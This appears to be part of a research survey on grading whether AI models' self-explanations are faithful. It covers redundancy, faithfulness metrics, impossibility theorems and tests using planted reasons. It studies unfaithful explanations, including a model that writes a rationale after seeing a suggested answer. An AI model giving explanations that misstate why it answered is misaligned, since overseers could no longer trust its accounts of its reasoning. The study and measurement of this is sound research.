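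For such purposes, a grader can read "because of A" as a claim about outputs, such as "A would have been enough without B". Edits can test that claim, and it is true of both programs. But sometimes the use of information matters in itself. Suppose B is a confidential letter that the employer must not consider. The thorough program breaks this rule and the quick one doesn't, even though both make the same decision about every applicant.

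Bias audits also have to account for redundant features. An application may reveal gender through a stated category, a first name and pronouns. Deleting only the category might leave every decision unchanged, even though the model would decide differently if all three changed, so the auditor needs to edit them as a group.

### Repeated facts in documents

Yuan and colleagues measured how often this kind of redundancy occurs in a benchmark of questions about long documents with charts and tables. Of the questions they tested, 19.5% relied on a fact that also appeared outside the location marked as the evidence. The rate ranged from 4% for tutorial slides to 54% for financial reports. A language model did the labeling, and human reviewers found that it had missed some copies. Correcting for the missed copies raises the overall estimate to about 30%.

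They then hid the marked evidence from four models and checked whether correct answers survived. The table compares questions where the input contained a copy of the fact with questions where they had found none:

| Model | Copy exists, marked evidence hidden | Copy exists, all instances hidden | No known copy, evidence hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9% | 30.8% | 20.4% |
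| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8% | 53.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76.0% | 20.0% | 11.4% |

Among correct answers whose evidence had a copy elsewhere in the input, 41% to 56% were unaffected when the marked evidence was hidden but became wrong when every instance was hidden. In these cases, a grader who hid only one passage would have marked "I got this figure from the chart" as false. Each percentage rests on only 25 to 32 answers, but the gap between hiding the marked evidence and hiding every instance is large for every model. Hiding random text of the same area changed far fewer answers.

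Attribution scores also change when a fact is repeated. Yuan and colleagues ran a method that removes random combinations of passages and fits a score to each passage. When there was a copy, the method split the credit, as the Shapley value does. The marked passage received about a third of its usual score, and all the copies together received about as much as a single passage normally does.

In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) instead propose crediting a passage only for information that the rest of the input doesn't provide. In their example, someone asks for directions to a café and hears the same advice twice. They say the first adviser should get most of the credit and the second almost none. But their formula, like deleting one passage at a time, gives two exact duplicates zero credit each, because each is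 redundant given the other.

A passage in the input can be redundant with what the model learned in training. If a document says that Paris is the capital of France, deleting that sentence probably won't change the model's answer to a question about the capital. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses low deletion scores to identify passages whose content the model had already learned. But two passages that state the same unfamiliar fact would also score low, because deleting one leaves the other, and the method could mistake the fact for one learned in training. Asking the question with every copy removed would help to distinguish the two cases.

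### Words that act together

Much of the evidence on interactions comes from methods that mask many random combinations of words and fit a formula to the model's outputs. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress." Methods that score each word separately give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", while SPEX finds that the two words are positive as a pair. SPEX can search for interactions in inputs of about 1,000 words or other features because it assumes that only a few combinations matter.

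SPEX predicted the outputs for newly masked inputs up to 20% better than methods that score features separately, on three sets of long texts. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that the important combinations are usually nested, so if three words matter together, pairs of those words usually do too. Its method uses this pattern to cut the number of runs tenfold.

These results show that interactions matter for some tasks, but they don't show how common interactions are, because the SPEX researchers chose tasks that require models to combine information. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that the researchers tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets. It also questions their comparison with human labels, because the labels were lists that didn't specify which items worked together.

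Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, divided short user requests into at most eight parts and ran small decision models on every subset, which avoided approximation. A formula with only single parts and pairs explained a median of 86% to 93% of the variation in the outputs, so combinations of three or more usually added little. But a high probability didn't indicate whether evidence was redundant. In one request, a single word accounted for almost all of the model's 0.997 probability. In another, the model chose an option with probability 0.9999, and no single deletion changed its decision.

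### Why correlated features resist ranking

Redundancy also limits explanations that rank features by importance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can have all three of these properties:

- **Faithful:** it matches how much each model relies on each feature.
- **Stable:** it stays the same when the model is retrained with different random numbers.
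- **Complete:** it puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

For the proof, suppose that income and debt-to-income ratio carry almost the same information in a set of loan records. Two training runs may produce equally accurate models, one relying mainly on income and the other mainly on the ratio. A faithful ranking must put income first for the first model and the ratio first for the second, but a stable ranking must give both models the same order. A ranking can avoid this conflict only by reporting a tie. In the researchers' survey of 77 public datasets, rankings were unstable under retraining for 68% of the datasets.

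The theorem doesn't rule out a faithful feature ranking for one fixed model, which is what a grader of self-explanations usually needs. A model's explanation that income mattered more than the ratio may be correct for that model but false for the next version, even if its decisions hardly change. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores of many retrained models and reporting ties, but this is rarely affordable for a large language model. The average also describes a typical model rather than the one that made the decision. Caraker and colleagues warn that bias audits based on Shapley rankings can reach opposite conclusions after retraining. Instead of ranking correlated features, an auditor can change them together and report their combined effect, though that effect may also differ between models.

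### What it costs to test groups

An input with 20 features has 190 pairs and 1,048,576 subsets. Testing the original input, each feature deleted alone and each pair deleted together requires 211 versions of the input. If the output varies from run to run and each version needs 100 runs, that is 21,100 runs. Testing every subset would take about 105 million runs, or four months at ten runs per second.

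The compute needed to test single deletions is falling sharply. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) gives an algorithm that estimates the effect of each single deletion, and the number of runs it needs depends on the required accuracy, not the length of the input. But under the OR rule, the algorithm would only confirm with fewer runs that deleting A or B alone has no effect.

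A common shortcut is greedy search, which deletes the feature with the largest effect, then the next largest, and so on. Mueller suggests it as a compromise, but it can miss the redundant features it is meant to find. Under OR, deleting either recommendation alone has no effect, so the first step provides no basis for selecting either. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) also found greedy selection unreliable after testing all 32 subsets of five components of an AI agent's instructions.

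### Choosing which groups to test

The simplest solution is to use fewer, larger features. Eight sections of a job application have only 256 subsets, so the grader can test them all. The results are less detailed, however, because these tests can't detect redundancy within a section.

When smaller features matter, the grader can first screen for features whose effect alone differs from their effect in context. The grader deletes each feature from the full input, then adds it to an empty one. Under OR, recommendation A has no effect when deleted and the full effect when added, and under AND the reverse is true. For 20 features this takes 42 versions of the input, including the full and empty ones. Brom and Weigang tested a similar comparison on a model they had trained to treat two invented words as interchangeable. The comparison identified the redundancy with a score of 0.773, where 1 is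 perfect, while an interaction measure that used every subset scored 0.901. Oh screens this way to select 12 features, then tests only their 66 pairs.

*A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions* (2025) adds features in random order instead. If two features are redundant, whichever comes first contributes and the other adds nothing. For long inputs, random masks and a fitted formula may be the only computationally feasible choice. Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times *n* log₂ *n* masks for *n* features. For 20 features, that would be roughly 170 to 690 masks, although they tested only inputs with at least 60 features.

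Searching by meaning is often a better way to find redundant passages than searching blindly. Yuan and colleagues have a model state the fact in a passage, search the document for other passages that might contain it, and check whether each one establishes the same fact by itself. Hiding all the confirmed copies had 78% of the effect of hiding every copy in their annotations. Hiding every block of text that contained the same number or phrase also removed the answers, but it hid three times the area, and only 27% of the additional blocks were real copies.

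Deleting enough of any input will eventually change the output, so the grader should look for the smallest group of features whose deletion changes it. The grader should also compare that deletion with a control edit that removes the same amount of unrelated text.

The explanation can also narrow the search. If a model says it shortlisted an applicant because of A, the grader needs to test only pairs made up of A and a feature that could replace it or might be needed alongside it. For each pair, the grader runs the application with both features, with each alone and with neither.

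## Choosing a score when faithfulness metrics disagree

After running the edited inputs, the grader has to turn the results into a score. Researchers have proposed many formulas for this, usually called faithfulness metrics. Two metrics can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, even when the grader has measured every output exactly.

### Three common scores

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency grade an explanation that names a set of features, *R*. Let *s* be the probability that the model gives its original answer. The definitions, as Shanklin and colleagues state them, are:

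- **Comprehensiveness** = *s*(full input) − *s*(input without *R*). Higher is better, because deleting features that mattered should lower the probability.
- **Sufficiency** = *s*(full input) − *s*(only *R*). Lower is better, because features that were enough should keep the probability high by themselves.

Infidelity grades an explanation that gives every feature a number:

Infidelity = the average over edits *I* of (φ · *I* − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)])²

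Here *x* is the input, φ is the list of attribution scores, and *I* is the amount an edit subtracts from each feature. If every edit deletes whole features, φ · *I* is the sum of the deleted features' scores. Infidelity is therefore the average squared gap between the drop the explanation predicts and the actual drop, and lower is better.

Suppose a hiring model shortlists an applicant with probability 0.90. One explanation credits section A of the application, and another credits section B.

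| Explanation | Probability with only this section | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Probability without this section | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Because of A" | 0.60 | **0.30** | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| "Because of B" | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.65 | **0.25** |

Section A scores higher on sufficiency because it supports the model's output more strongly by itself, though the rest of the application can largely make up for its removal. Section B scores higher on comprehensiveness because the other sections can't replace what it adds. Both results are true of the model, and the explanation "because of A" could refer to either kind of importance.

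Infidelity also depends on which edits the grader includes. Under the earlier OR rule for two recommendations, an explanation that scores both at 0 has a perfect infidelity of 0 if the grader deletes only one recommendation at a time. If the grader also deletes both together, as often as each one alone, a perfect explanation would need two scores that are each 0 but add up to 1, which is impossible. The best possible scores are then 1/3 each, which give an infidelity of 1/9.

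Shanklin and colleagues prove that all three scores can conflict at once. Their example, rescaled here so that the full input has an output of 1, has four features. Deleting them one at a time lowers the output by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The table grades three explanations, using each one's two highest-ranked features for sufficiency and comprehensiveness:

| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
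|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | **0** | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.064 | **0.65** | 0.75 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.070 | 0.70 | **0.95** |

Each explanation is best on one score. The top row's explanation perfectly predicts the effect of deleting any one feature, but its two highest-ranked features alone produce an output of only 0.05.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also depend on how much of the input an explanation names. An explanation that names the whole input gets a perfect sufficiency of 0 and usually the highest possible comprehensiveness. Graders can cut ranked lists to the same length or average the scores over several lengths. Prose explanations have no ranking, so graders should compare only those that name about the same amount of the input.

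### Three choices behind every score

Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published scores in a common form. Each score specifies which comparisons to make, what model response counts in the explanation's favor, and how to combine the results.

Comprehensiveness makes one comparison and counts a fall in probability as favorable. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) also counts falls as favorable, but it averages the results of deleting the top feature, then the top two, and so on. The prediction gap on important features counts a change in either direction as favorable. If deleting a feature raises the probability from 0.90 to 0.95, the change improves the explanation's prediction gap score but worsens its comprehensiveness score.

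Scores could disagree for three reasons. Researchers might have different ideas of faithfulness, with some requiring an explanation to match the model's internal computation and others its behavior. They might share an idea of faithfulness but specify its details differently. Or they might be trying to measure the same quantity but make different errors.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the eight scores disagree because they are based on different readings of what the explanation claims, although all eight check it against the model's outputs. The common form also reproduces each score's rankings exactly, so the differences come from the scores' definitions, not from estimation error. They conclude that faithfulness is "incompletely specified". On this view, two scores can disagree without either being broken, and the grader should ask which one fits the explanation's use.

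This argument is convincing for the eight scores, but the agreement about outputs partly follows from the common form, which includes only scores that compare a fixed model's outputs. It excludes retraining methods such as ROAR and any test that intervenes inside the model. Someone who insists that Alice's bank refused her because of her gender, whatever the edits show, has a different idea of faithfulness, and choosing between output-based scores won't settle that disagreement. The authors limit their conclusion to the kinds of score they studied.

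### How far a purpose can settle the choice

The credit notice shows how much a specific use can determine the choice of score. The Wells Fargo procedure uses Shapley values to calculate each factor's share. Shanklin and colleagues examine two choices in it: which approved profile to use for comparison, and how to treat factors that act together.

The purpose of the notice largely determines which profile to use. A notice meant to show applicants where they fell short needs a profile close to the approval threshold, and one of the methods the official interpretation suggests compares them with people at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's researchers allow such a profile, but their example uses a stronger one, at the favorable 75th percentile on every factor.

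The purpose doesn't determine how to treat factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4 when they occur together, but have no effect separately. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally between credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the figure for credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

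Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case. But when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one alone would leave the penalty in place, so neither would appear on the notice. The purpose of the notice is a reason to doubt the Shapley ranking here, but it doesn't give us a replacement that works in every case.

### Whether disagreement is a sign of poor measurement

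Other researchers see the disagreement as evidence that the scores are poor measures. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) applied reliability tests from psychology to scores for saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that mattered to a model. One test checks whether different scores rise and fall together on the same maps. Shanklin and colleagues interpret the result as showing that the scores don't measure the same notion of fidelity. They also quote Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2025), who concluded that some scores "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

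*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) treats each image as a rater that ranks the explanation methods, then checks whether the raters agree. It notes that reliability is necessary for validity but doesn't guarantee it, since a score can give consistent results and still measure the wrong thing.

Low agreement between different scores is weak evidence of poor measurement. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency should diverge whenever features are redundant or act together, and they diverged for sections A and B without any measurement error. Instability within one score is much stronger evidence. If the ranking reverses when the grader repeats the runs or harmlessly changes the wording, the score is unreliable whatever it is supposed to measure. Changing the method of blanking out a feature is harder to classify. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of method may introduce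 error in some settings and be part of the claim in others.

A grader should therefore check that the scores are stable before interpreting a disagreement between them. If the probabilities for sections A and B came from 50 runs of each version, the gap of 0.10 in sufficiency would be about one standard error, and the gap of 0.15 in comprehensiveness would be about 1.7. Neither ranking would be distinguishable from chance, so the conflict could be noise.

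### How large the disagreements are

Much of the evidence concerns disagreement between attribution methods, which produce explanations, rather than between the scores that grade them. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists, 84% of whom said they encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. The researchers also compared the explanations that different methods gave for the same predictions. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) report a median rank correlation below 0.5 across six methods and four tasks.

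These methods may disagree because they measure different things. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) reproduce the disagreement on criminal justice data. They argue that it comes mainly from how the methods measure effects, including the baseline they use, rather than from their quality. One of their simulated variables adds its own value to the output and averages 2. When its value is 2, it gets a credit of 2 if the baseline is zero but no credit if the baseline is the average.

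For scores that grade self-explanations, *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning* compared two tests on explanations from four models. The minimal-edit test changes the explanation just enough to support another answer, then checks whether the model switches to that answer. The three-part test averages three checks:

- whether the explanation contains enough to answer questions drawn from it
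- whether rewriting it to support another answer changes the model's answer
- whether the model notices that information is missing when its keywords are blacked out

On ECQA, the set of common-sense questions, the tests produced opposite results for 48.3% of explanations on average. The rate ranged from 35.8% for Mistral-7B to 54.2% for Llama-70B, and the average across six datasets was 50.4%.

Two unrelated tests that each passed half of the explanations would also disagree half the time, so these figures suggest that the tests have little in common. But the rate of disagreement depends on the threshold the researchers chose. The three-part test scores each explanation from 0 to 1, and they counted an explanation as faithful if its score was at or above the 75th percentile for that model and dataset. This should pass about a quarter of explanations, though on ECQA it passed at least a third,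 probably because many scores were tied at the threshold. Both tests also work mainly by editing the explanation, so they show whether it can influence the answer, but reveal little about which parts of the question produced the answer.

Training is another way to test whether scores measure the same thing. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) sampled several chains of thought for each question and graded them with one score. They then trained three small models on the best-graded examples, in some runs also teaching them to avoid the worst. To compute four of their scores, they altered the chain of thought by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, replacing it with filler or paraphrasing it.

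These four scores seem to overlap only partly in what they measure. Training on one improved another in 45 of 72 cases on one dataset and 51 of 72 on the other. We would expect about 36 improvements per dataset by chance if the scores were unrelated, and nearly 72 if they measured the same thing.

Two of the scores may even conflict. Training models to change their answers when the reasoning contains a mistake worsened the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because a good paraphrasing score requires the answer to stay the same, while the other three scores require it to change. Training on a score measured by making the model forget individual reasoning steps improved the other scores more consistently, in 47 of 55 cases. The researchers don't claim that any of these scores is valid, so even a consistent improvement may not mean the explanations are more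 faithful. A developer who trains on one score should at least report results on another that tests a different claim.

### Why deletion scores can't be compared across models

A perfectly faithful explanation can get a worse score for one model than for another. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with two models that each output a weighted sum of four features. The weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. With all four features present, both models output 1, and the weights are the correct attribution scores.

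To calculate the AOPC version of comprehensiveness, the grader deletes the features from the most important to the least and averages the total drop after each deletion:

- **First model:** (0.4 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.75
- **Second model:** (0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.90

The second model scores higher only because it relies on fewer features. Interactions between features also affect the score. In their example, no explanation, however faithful, can score above 0.6 if the model combines pairs of features with OR, while the limit is 0.925 if the same model uses AND.

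Edin and colleagues found similar differences in real language models. On short restaurant and business reviews, the highest achievable score averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first but poor for the second. They identified eleven published studies that compared such scores across models without accounting for these different maximums.

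Their remedy rescales each score by the lowest and highest values that any order of deletion could produce for that model and input:

Normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Raw scores can range from 0.50 to 0.75 for the first additive model and from 0.35 to 0.90 for the second, so after normalization both correct explanations score 1. An explanation with a raw score of 0.70 gets 0.80 for the first model and 0.64 for the second. In the researchers' experiments, normalization often changed which model appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but it rarely changed the order of attribution methods within one model, so a grader who compares explanations of a single model can usually skip normalization.

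Finding the two limits takes many runs. With eight features there are 40,320 possible orders, but these use only 256 different inputs, so 256 runs are enough to find the limits exactly. For longer inputs, Edin and colleagues keep only the most promising orders at each step. With 100 words and five orders kept, this takes about 50,000 runs, which is manageable for a small model but requires a lot of computation for a chat assistant. They had to keep 1,000 orders for one news dataset, perhaps because some words mattered only when deleted together.

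### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Shapley values may seem to offer a way around the conflict between deletion scores, since they always add up to the right total. But Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this property can make them useless for predicting what a change to the input would do. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is both:

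- **Complete:** the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of baseline inputs.
- **Linear:** if the model simply adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own effect.

The popular methods SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

Suppose two lenders' models use only income. Both approve an applicant with probability 0.8 and have an average approval probability of 0.5 across all applicants. Completeness requires income to get a score of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 in both models. But near this applicant's income, the probability may rise with income in one model and fall in the other. The applicant can't tell from the score whether earning slightly more would help, because the score also depends on how the model treats people with very different incomes.

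The theorem extends this to any pair of behaviors near the input, if the models considered are flexible enough, as neural networks usually are. For a test based only on the attribution score, the worst-case true positive and true negative rates add up to at most 1, which is no better than random guessing. In experiments on eight datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were also close to random guessing in most cases, so the problem isn't limited to contrived models.

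The theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey suggest when they say it means that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, making disagreement unavoidable. It doesn't cover methods that lack either property, and the researchers who proved it show that a simple gradient, the output's rate of change at the input, correctly detects sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. The theorem also assumes features that can take many values, so it doesn't directly apply to deleting a word, which is either present or absent. Shapley values can still mislead in that case. For example, each of the two recommendations received one half under both the OR and the AND rule.

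The theorem also doesn't rule out testing a model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that running the model on enough altered inputs will reveal whether it responds to a feature, as long as its output can't change too abruptly. In their example, about 20,000 runs detect over 90% of the cases where ten features matter, with no false alarms. A grader checking a specific claim often needs far fewer runs, because the grader can tell from the claim which edit to make.

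### Matching the score to the claim

The grader should therefore decide what the explanation claims before choosing a score. Infidelity is suitable when an explanation gives numbers, but self-explanations rarely do. Most make one of the claims below, where X and Y are features of the input. All tests should use repeated runs and a control edit.

| Claim | Score that tests it | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
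| "I would have answered otherwise without X" | How often the answer changes when the grader deletes or replaces X | High comprehensiveness isn't enough, since a fall in probability from 0.90 to 0.65 usually leaves the answer unchanged |
| "X alone was enough" | Sufficiency, keeping only X | Run the model without X or anything else too, because it may give the same answer to an empty input |
| "X mattered more than Y" | Comprehensiveness of X against that of Y, or their Shapley values if the claim is about shares | If these measures, or sufficiency, put X and Y in different orders, the claim is too vague to grade |
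| "Y played no part" | The change from deleting Y, both from the full input and after deleting features that could replace it | A clear change refutes the claim, but no change shows only that Y didn't affect the outputs tested, and the model may still have used it |

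## Testing the grading method on models whose reasons are known

Even a score that matches the claim being tested may not distinguish true explanations from false ones. Researchers don't know the reasons behind an ordinary model's answers, but they can build a model that answers for a reason they chose, then check whether the score recovers that reason.

### Diagnosticity

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, proposed a measure for such checks. Diagnosticity is how often a faithfulness metric scores a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one:

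*D*(*F*) = *P*(*F* scores *u* above *v*, given that *u* is more faithful than *v*)

Here *F* is the metric, and *u* and *v* are two explanations of the same answer. A perfect metric gets 1, and one that assigns scores at random gets 0.5.

Chan and colleagues did not know for certain which explanation in each pair was more faithful. They generated the one they expected to be more faithful with standard attribution methods, which derive each word's importance from the model's behavior or its gradients. They generated the other by giving each word a random number between 0 and 1. They proved that if each pair has less than a 5% chance of being in the wrong order, the measured diagnosticity is off by less than 5 percentage points.

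On film reviews and news articles, the real explanation scored better on comprehensiveness in about 76% of pairs and on sufficiency in about 74%. It scored better in about 9% of pairs on a cruder metric, based only on whether deleting the top-ranked word changes the answer.

Random explanations make this test too easy because a metric only has to distinguish an informed ranking from noise. An unfaithful self-explanation is usually fluent and relevant, and wrong only about what mattered to the model's answer. The test is also partly circular. One of the attribution methods ranks words by how far the answer's probability falls when each is deleted, and comprehensiveness gives higher scores to explanations that name such words. Comprehensiveness would therefore do well on those pairs even if deletion were a poor guide to what the model used.

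The results also depend on the setup. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) ran the same kind of test with other models and attribution methods. Comprehensiveness scored 0.394 and sufficiency 0.349, both worse than chance. When they blanked out only part of each word's internal representation, in proportion to the word's importance, the scores rose to 0.529 and 0.462. These versions of the metrics set negative changes to zero, which creates ties that may explain some of the low scores.

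### One answer for two different reasons

Random words don't form an explanation, so testing metrics for self-explanations requires a different kind of false example. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, create one by giving two copies of a model different facts:

1. Choose a question, such as "Is Rihanna a singer?"
2. Tell one copy that Rihanna is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer.
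3. Write an explanation to match each copy. Both copies should answer no, one because she is a researcher and the other because she is a lawyer.
4. Use the metric to score both explanations on the first copy. The researcher explanation should score higher.

They call the share of correct preferences causal diagnosticity. Both explanations are fluent and relevant, and they differ only in the planted reason. The study has four tasks:

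- **Fact-checking** uses yes-or-no questions like the one about Rihanna.
- **Analogy** asks, for example, which country is to Paris as Greece is to Athens. One copy believes that Paris is the capital of France. The other believes that Lyon is the capital but that Paris is still a French city, so it has to rely on a different relation.
- **Object counting** asks how many items in a list belong to a category. If a model learns that a countertop is a fruit and a grape is furniture, the number of fruits stays the same but the items counted change.
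- **Multi-step reasoning** changes one fact in a longer argument. Genghis Khan might have seven children or eleven, but either way he has more than Julius Caesar's three.

Four of the six metrics alter the chain of thought and measure the change in the answer's probability. Each makes a different edit: cutting the chain short (Early Answering), replacing it with dots (Filler Tokens), inserting a mistake, or paraphrasing it. Simulatability measures whether the explanation helps a smaller model predict the answer. CC-SHAP, from Parcalabescu and Frank, compares each input word's contribution to the answer with its contribution to the explanation. Only CC-SHAP perturbs the input, so the study provides more evidence about editing explanations than about editing inputs.

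These are the main results, rounded to two decimal places, with Qwen2.5-7B before the slash and Gemma-2-9B after it:

| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogy | Counting | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Answering | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.53 / 0.86 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| Filler Tokens | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.56 / 0.81 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
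| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.43 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.53 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.49 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after answer | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.44 / 0.66 |
| Simulatability | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.51 |

Of the 56 scores, 38 lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so most metrics did little better than chance at identifying the planted reason. Only Filler Tokens scored above 0.5 on every task with both models.

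The metric's success may have little to do with the dots. In one variant, Zaman and Srivastava replaced each explanation, however long, with the same short string. The altered text is identical for both explanations, so its effect cancels out when the metric compares them. The metric therefore gives the higher score to whichever explanation makes the model more confident in its answer. This variant did better than the original on three tasks and about as well on counting.

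In this test, a model told that Rihanna is a researcher may lose confidence when it reads that she is a lawyer, because the two statements conflict. But many unfaithful explanations don't conflict with anything the model has been told. For example, one model wrote an argument about electrical paths after seeing the answer a professor suggested. The argument probably increased the model's confidence in that answer, so Filler Tokens might well score it as faithful.

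Filler Tokens also lost its lead under other conditions. The main experiments used explanations that the researchers had prepared to match the planted facts. When Qwen wrote its own explanations, Filler Tokens' average score across the four tasks fell from 0.675 to 0.504. On the analogy task, it scored 0.934 with a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen but 0.218 with a 72-billion-parameter version. No metric stayed above 0.5 in every condition.

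### What a score of zero means

An earlier version of *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, from February 2025, included a seventh metric, the word-insertion test. On explanations that Qwen wrote itself, this metric scored 0.001 on fact-checking and 0.000 on the other three tasks. The scores are this low mostly because of how the researchers counted ties, not because the metric almost always rated the unfaithful explanation as more faithful.

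An explanation can only pass or fail this test. Suppose a grader has ten questions, each with a faithful and an unfaithful explanation, and inserting "blue" changes the answer every time. Because the explanations are about researchers and lawyers, they don't mention "blue", so both fail on every question and the result is ten ties.

The earlier version counted a tie as a failure, so the metric would score 0 out of 10. The published version counts a tie as half a success, which would raise the score to 5 out of 10. The table shows how the two rules treat other possible results:

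| Results for ten pairs | Score if a tie counts as 0 | Score if a tie counts as ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ties | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 8 ties, 2 correct | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 5 correct, 5 reversed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 reversed | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Under the earlier rule, a metric could score zero either because it never distinguishes the explanations or because it always ranks the wrong one higher. The second kind of metric would be very useful, because a grader could reverse its rankings.

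Simulatability shows the same effect in real data. When Qwen wrote its own explanations for the analogy task, simulatability scored 0.010 under the earlier rule and 0.500 in the published version. If the results are otherwise comparable, about 98% of the pairs were ties. Ties also account for much of the low score, 9%, that Chan and colleagues found for deleting the top-ranked word, because this deletion rarely changes the answer. Counting ties as half would raise that score to at most about 55%.

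Half credit for ties is fairer, but it can't make a binary metric more informative. A score of 0.5 may mean either that the metric never distinguishes the explanations or that it ranks them at random. A grader should therefore report the shares of correct, reversed and tied pairs separately.

The more basic reason the published version omits word insertion is that the test needs a new explanation for each edited question, whereas this framework scores a fixed pair of explanations for the original question. The framework also excludes metrics that give one score for a whole dataset, such as the correlation Siegel and colleagues proposed. The figure of 0.000 is therefore not good evidence against word insertion, though the study provides no evidence for it either.

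### The gain from continuous scores

Metrics that use probabilities produce fewer ties. Using Qwen, Zaman and Srivastava compared binary and continuous versions of the four metrics that alter the chain of thought. On fact-checking, the score for Filler Tokens rose from 0.500 with the binary version to 0.828 with the continuous one, and the score for Early Answering rose from 0.496 to 0.756. Across the four metrics and four tasks, the continuous version scored higher in 12 of 16 comparisons. Paraphrasing was the main exception, scoring lower on three tasks.

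A continuous score can also break a tie by chance. If the answer's probability falls by 0.301 for one explanation and 0.300 for the other, diagnosticity counts this as a full success or failure, even if a trivial change in wording would reverse the order. Zaman and Srivastava found that some of the metrics were very sensitive to such minor noise. Repeating the comparison with trivial rewordings would show which results are stable.

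### When the planted reason doesn't take hold

The test assumes that editing the model successfully adds the new fact. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. The faithful explanation should have lower perplexity under the edited model. It did for nearly all fact-checking pairs but for fewer than half of the analogy pairs, probably because the models had already learned the real capitals.

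Failed edits can make a good metric look bad. Suppose the labels "faithful" and "unfaithful" are correct for a share *r* of the pairs and reversed for the rest. If the metric is equally accurate on both groups, its measured diagnosticity is:

measured *D* = *rD* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *D*)

A metric with a true diagnosticity of 0.9 would score 0.74 if 80% of the labels were correct. If only half were correct, every metric would score 0.5.

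Zaman and Srivastava call their main analogy results unreliable for this reason. Those results include the highest and lowest scores in the table, which CC-SHAP received on Gemma (0.94) and Qwen (0.32).

The perplexity check also has a weakness on the analogy task, because the two explanations are different sentences, one about capitals and the other about cities. In the fact-checking task, they differ by only a word or so. One analogy sentence may have lower perplexity because it is more common, whether or not the edit worked.

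The main experiments planted the facts by adding them to the prompt. The researchers also tried MEMIT, which changes the model's weights instead. MEMIT worked better for analogy and counting, but the success rate for fact-checking fell by nearly half. All the metrics then scored between 0.476 and 0.541 on fact-checking, about what the formula predicts when half of the labels are wrong. Failed edits don't explain all of the low scores, because no metric scored above 0.58 on counting, where MEMIT's edits worked better.

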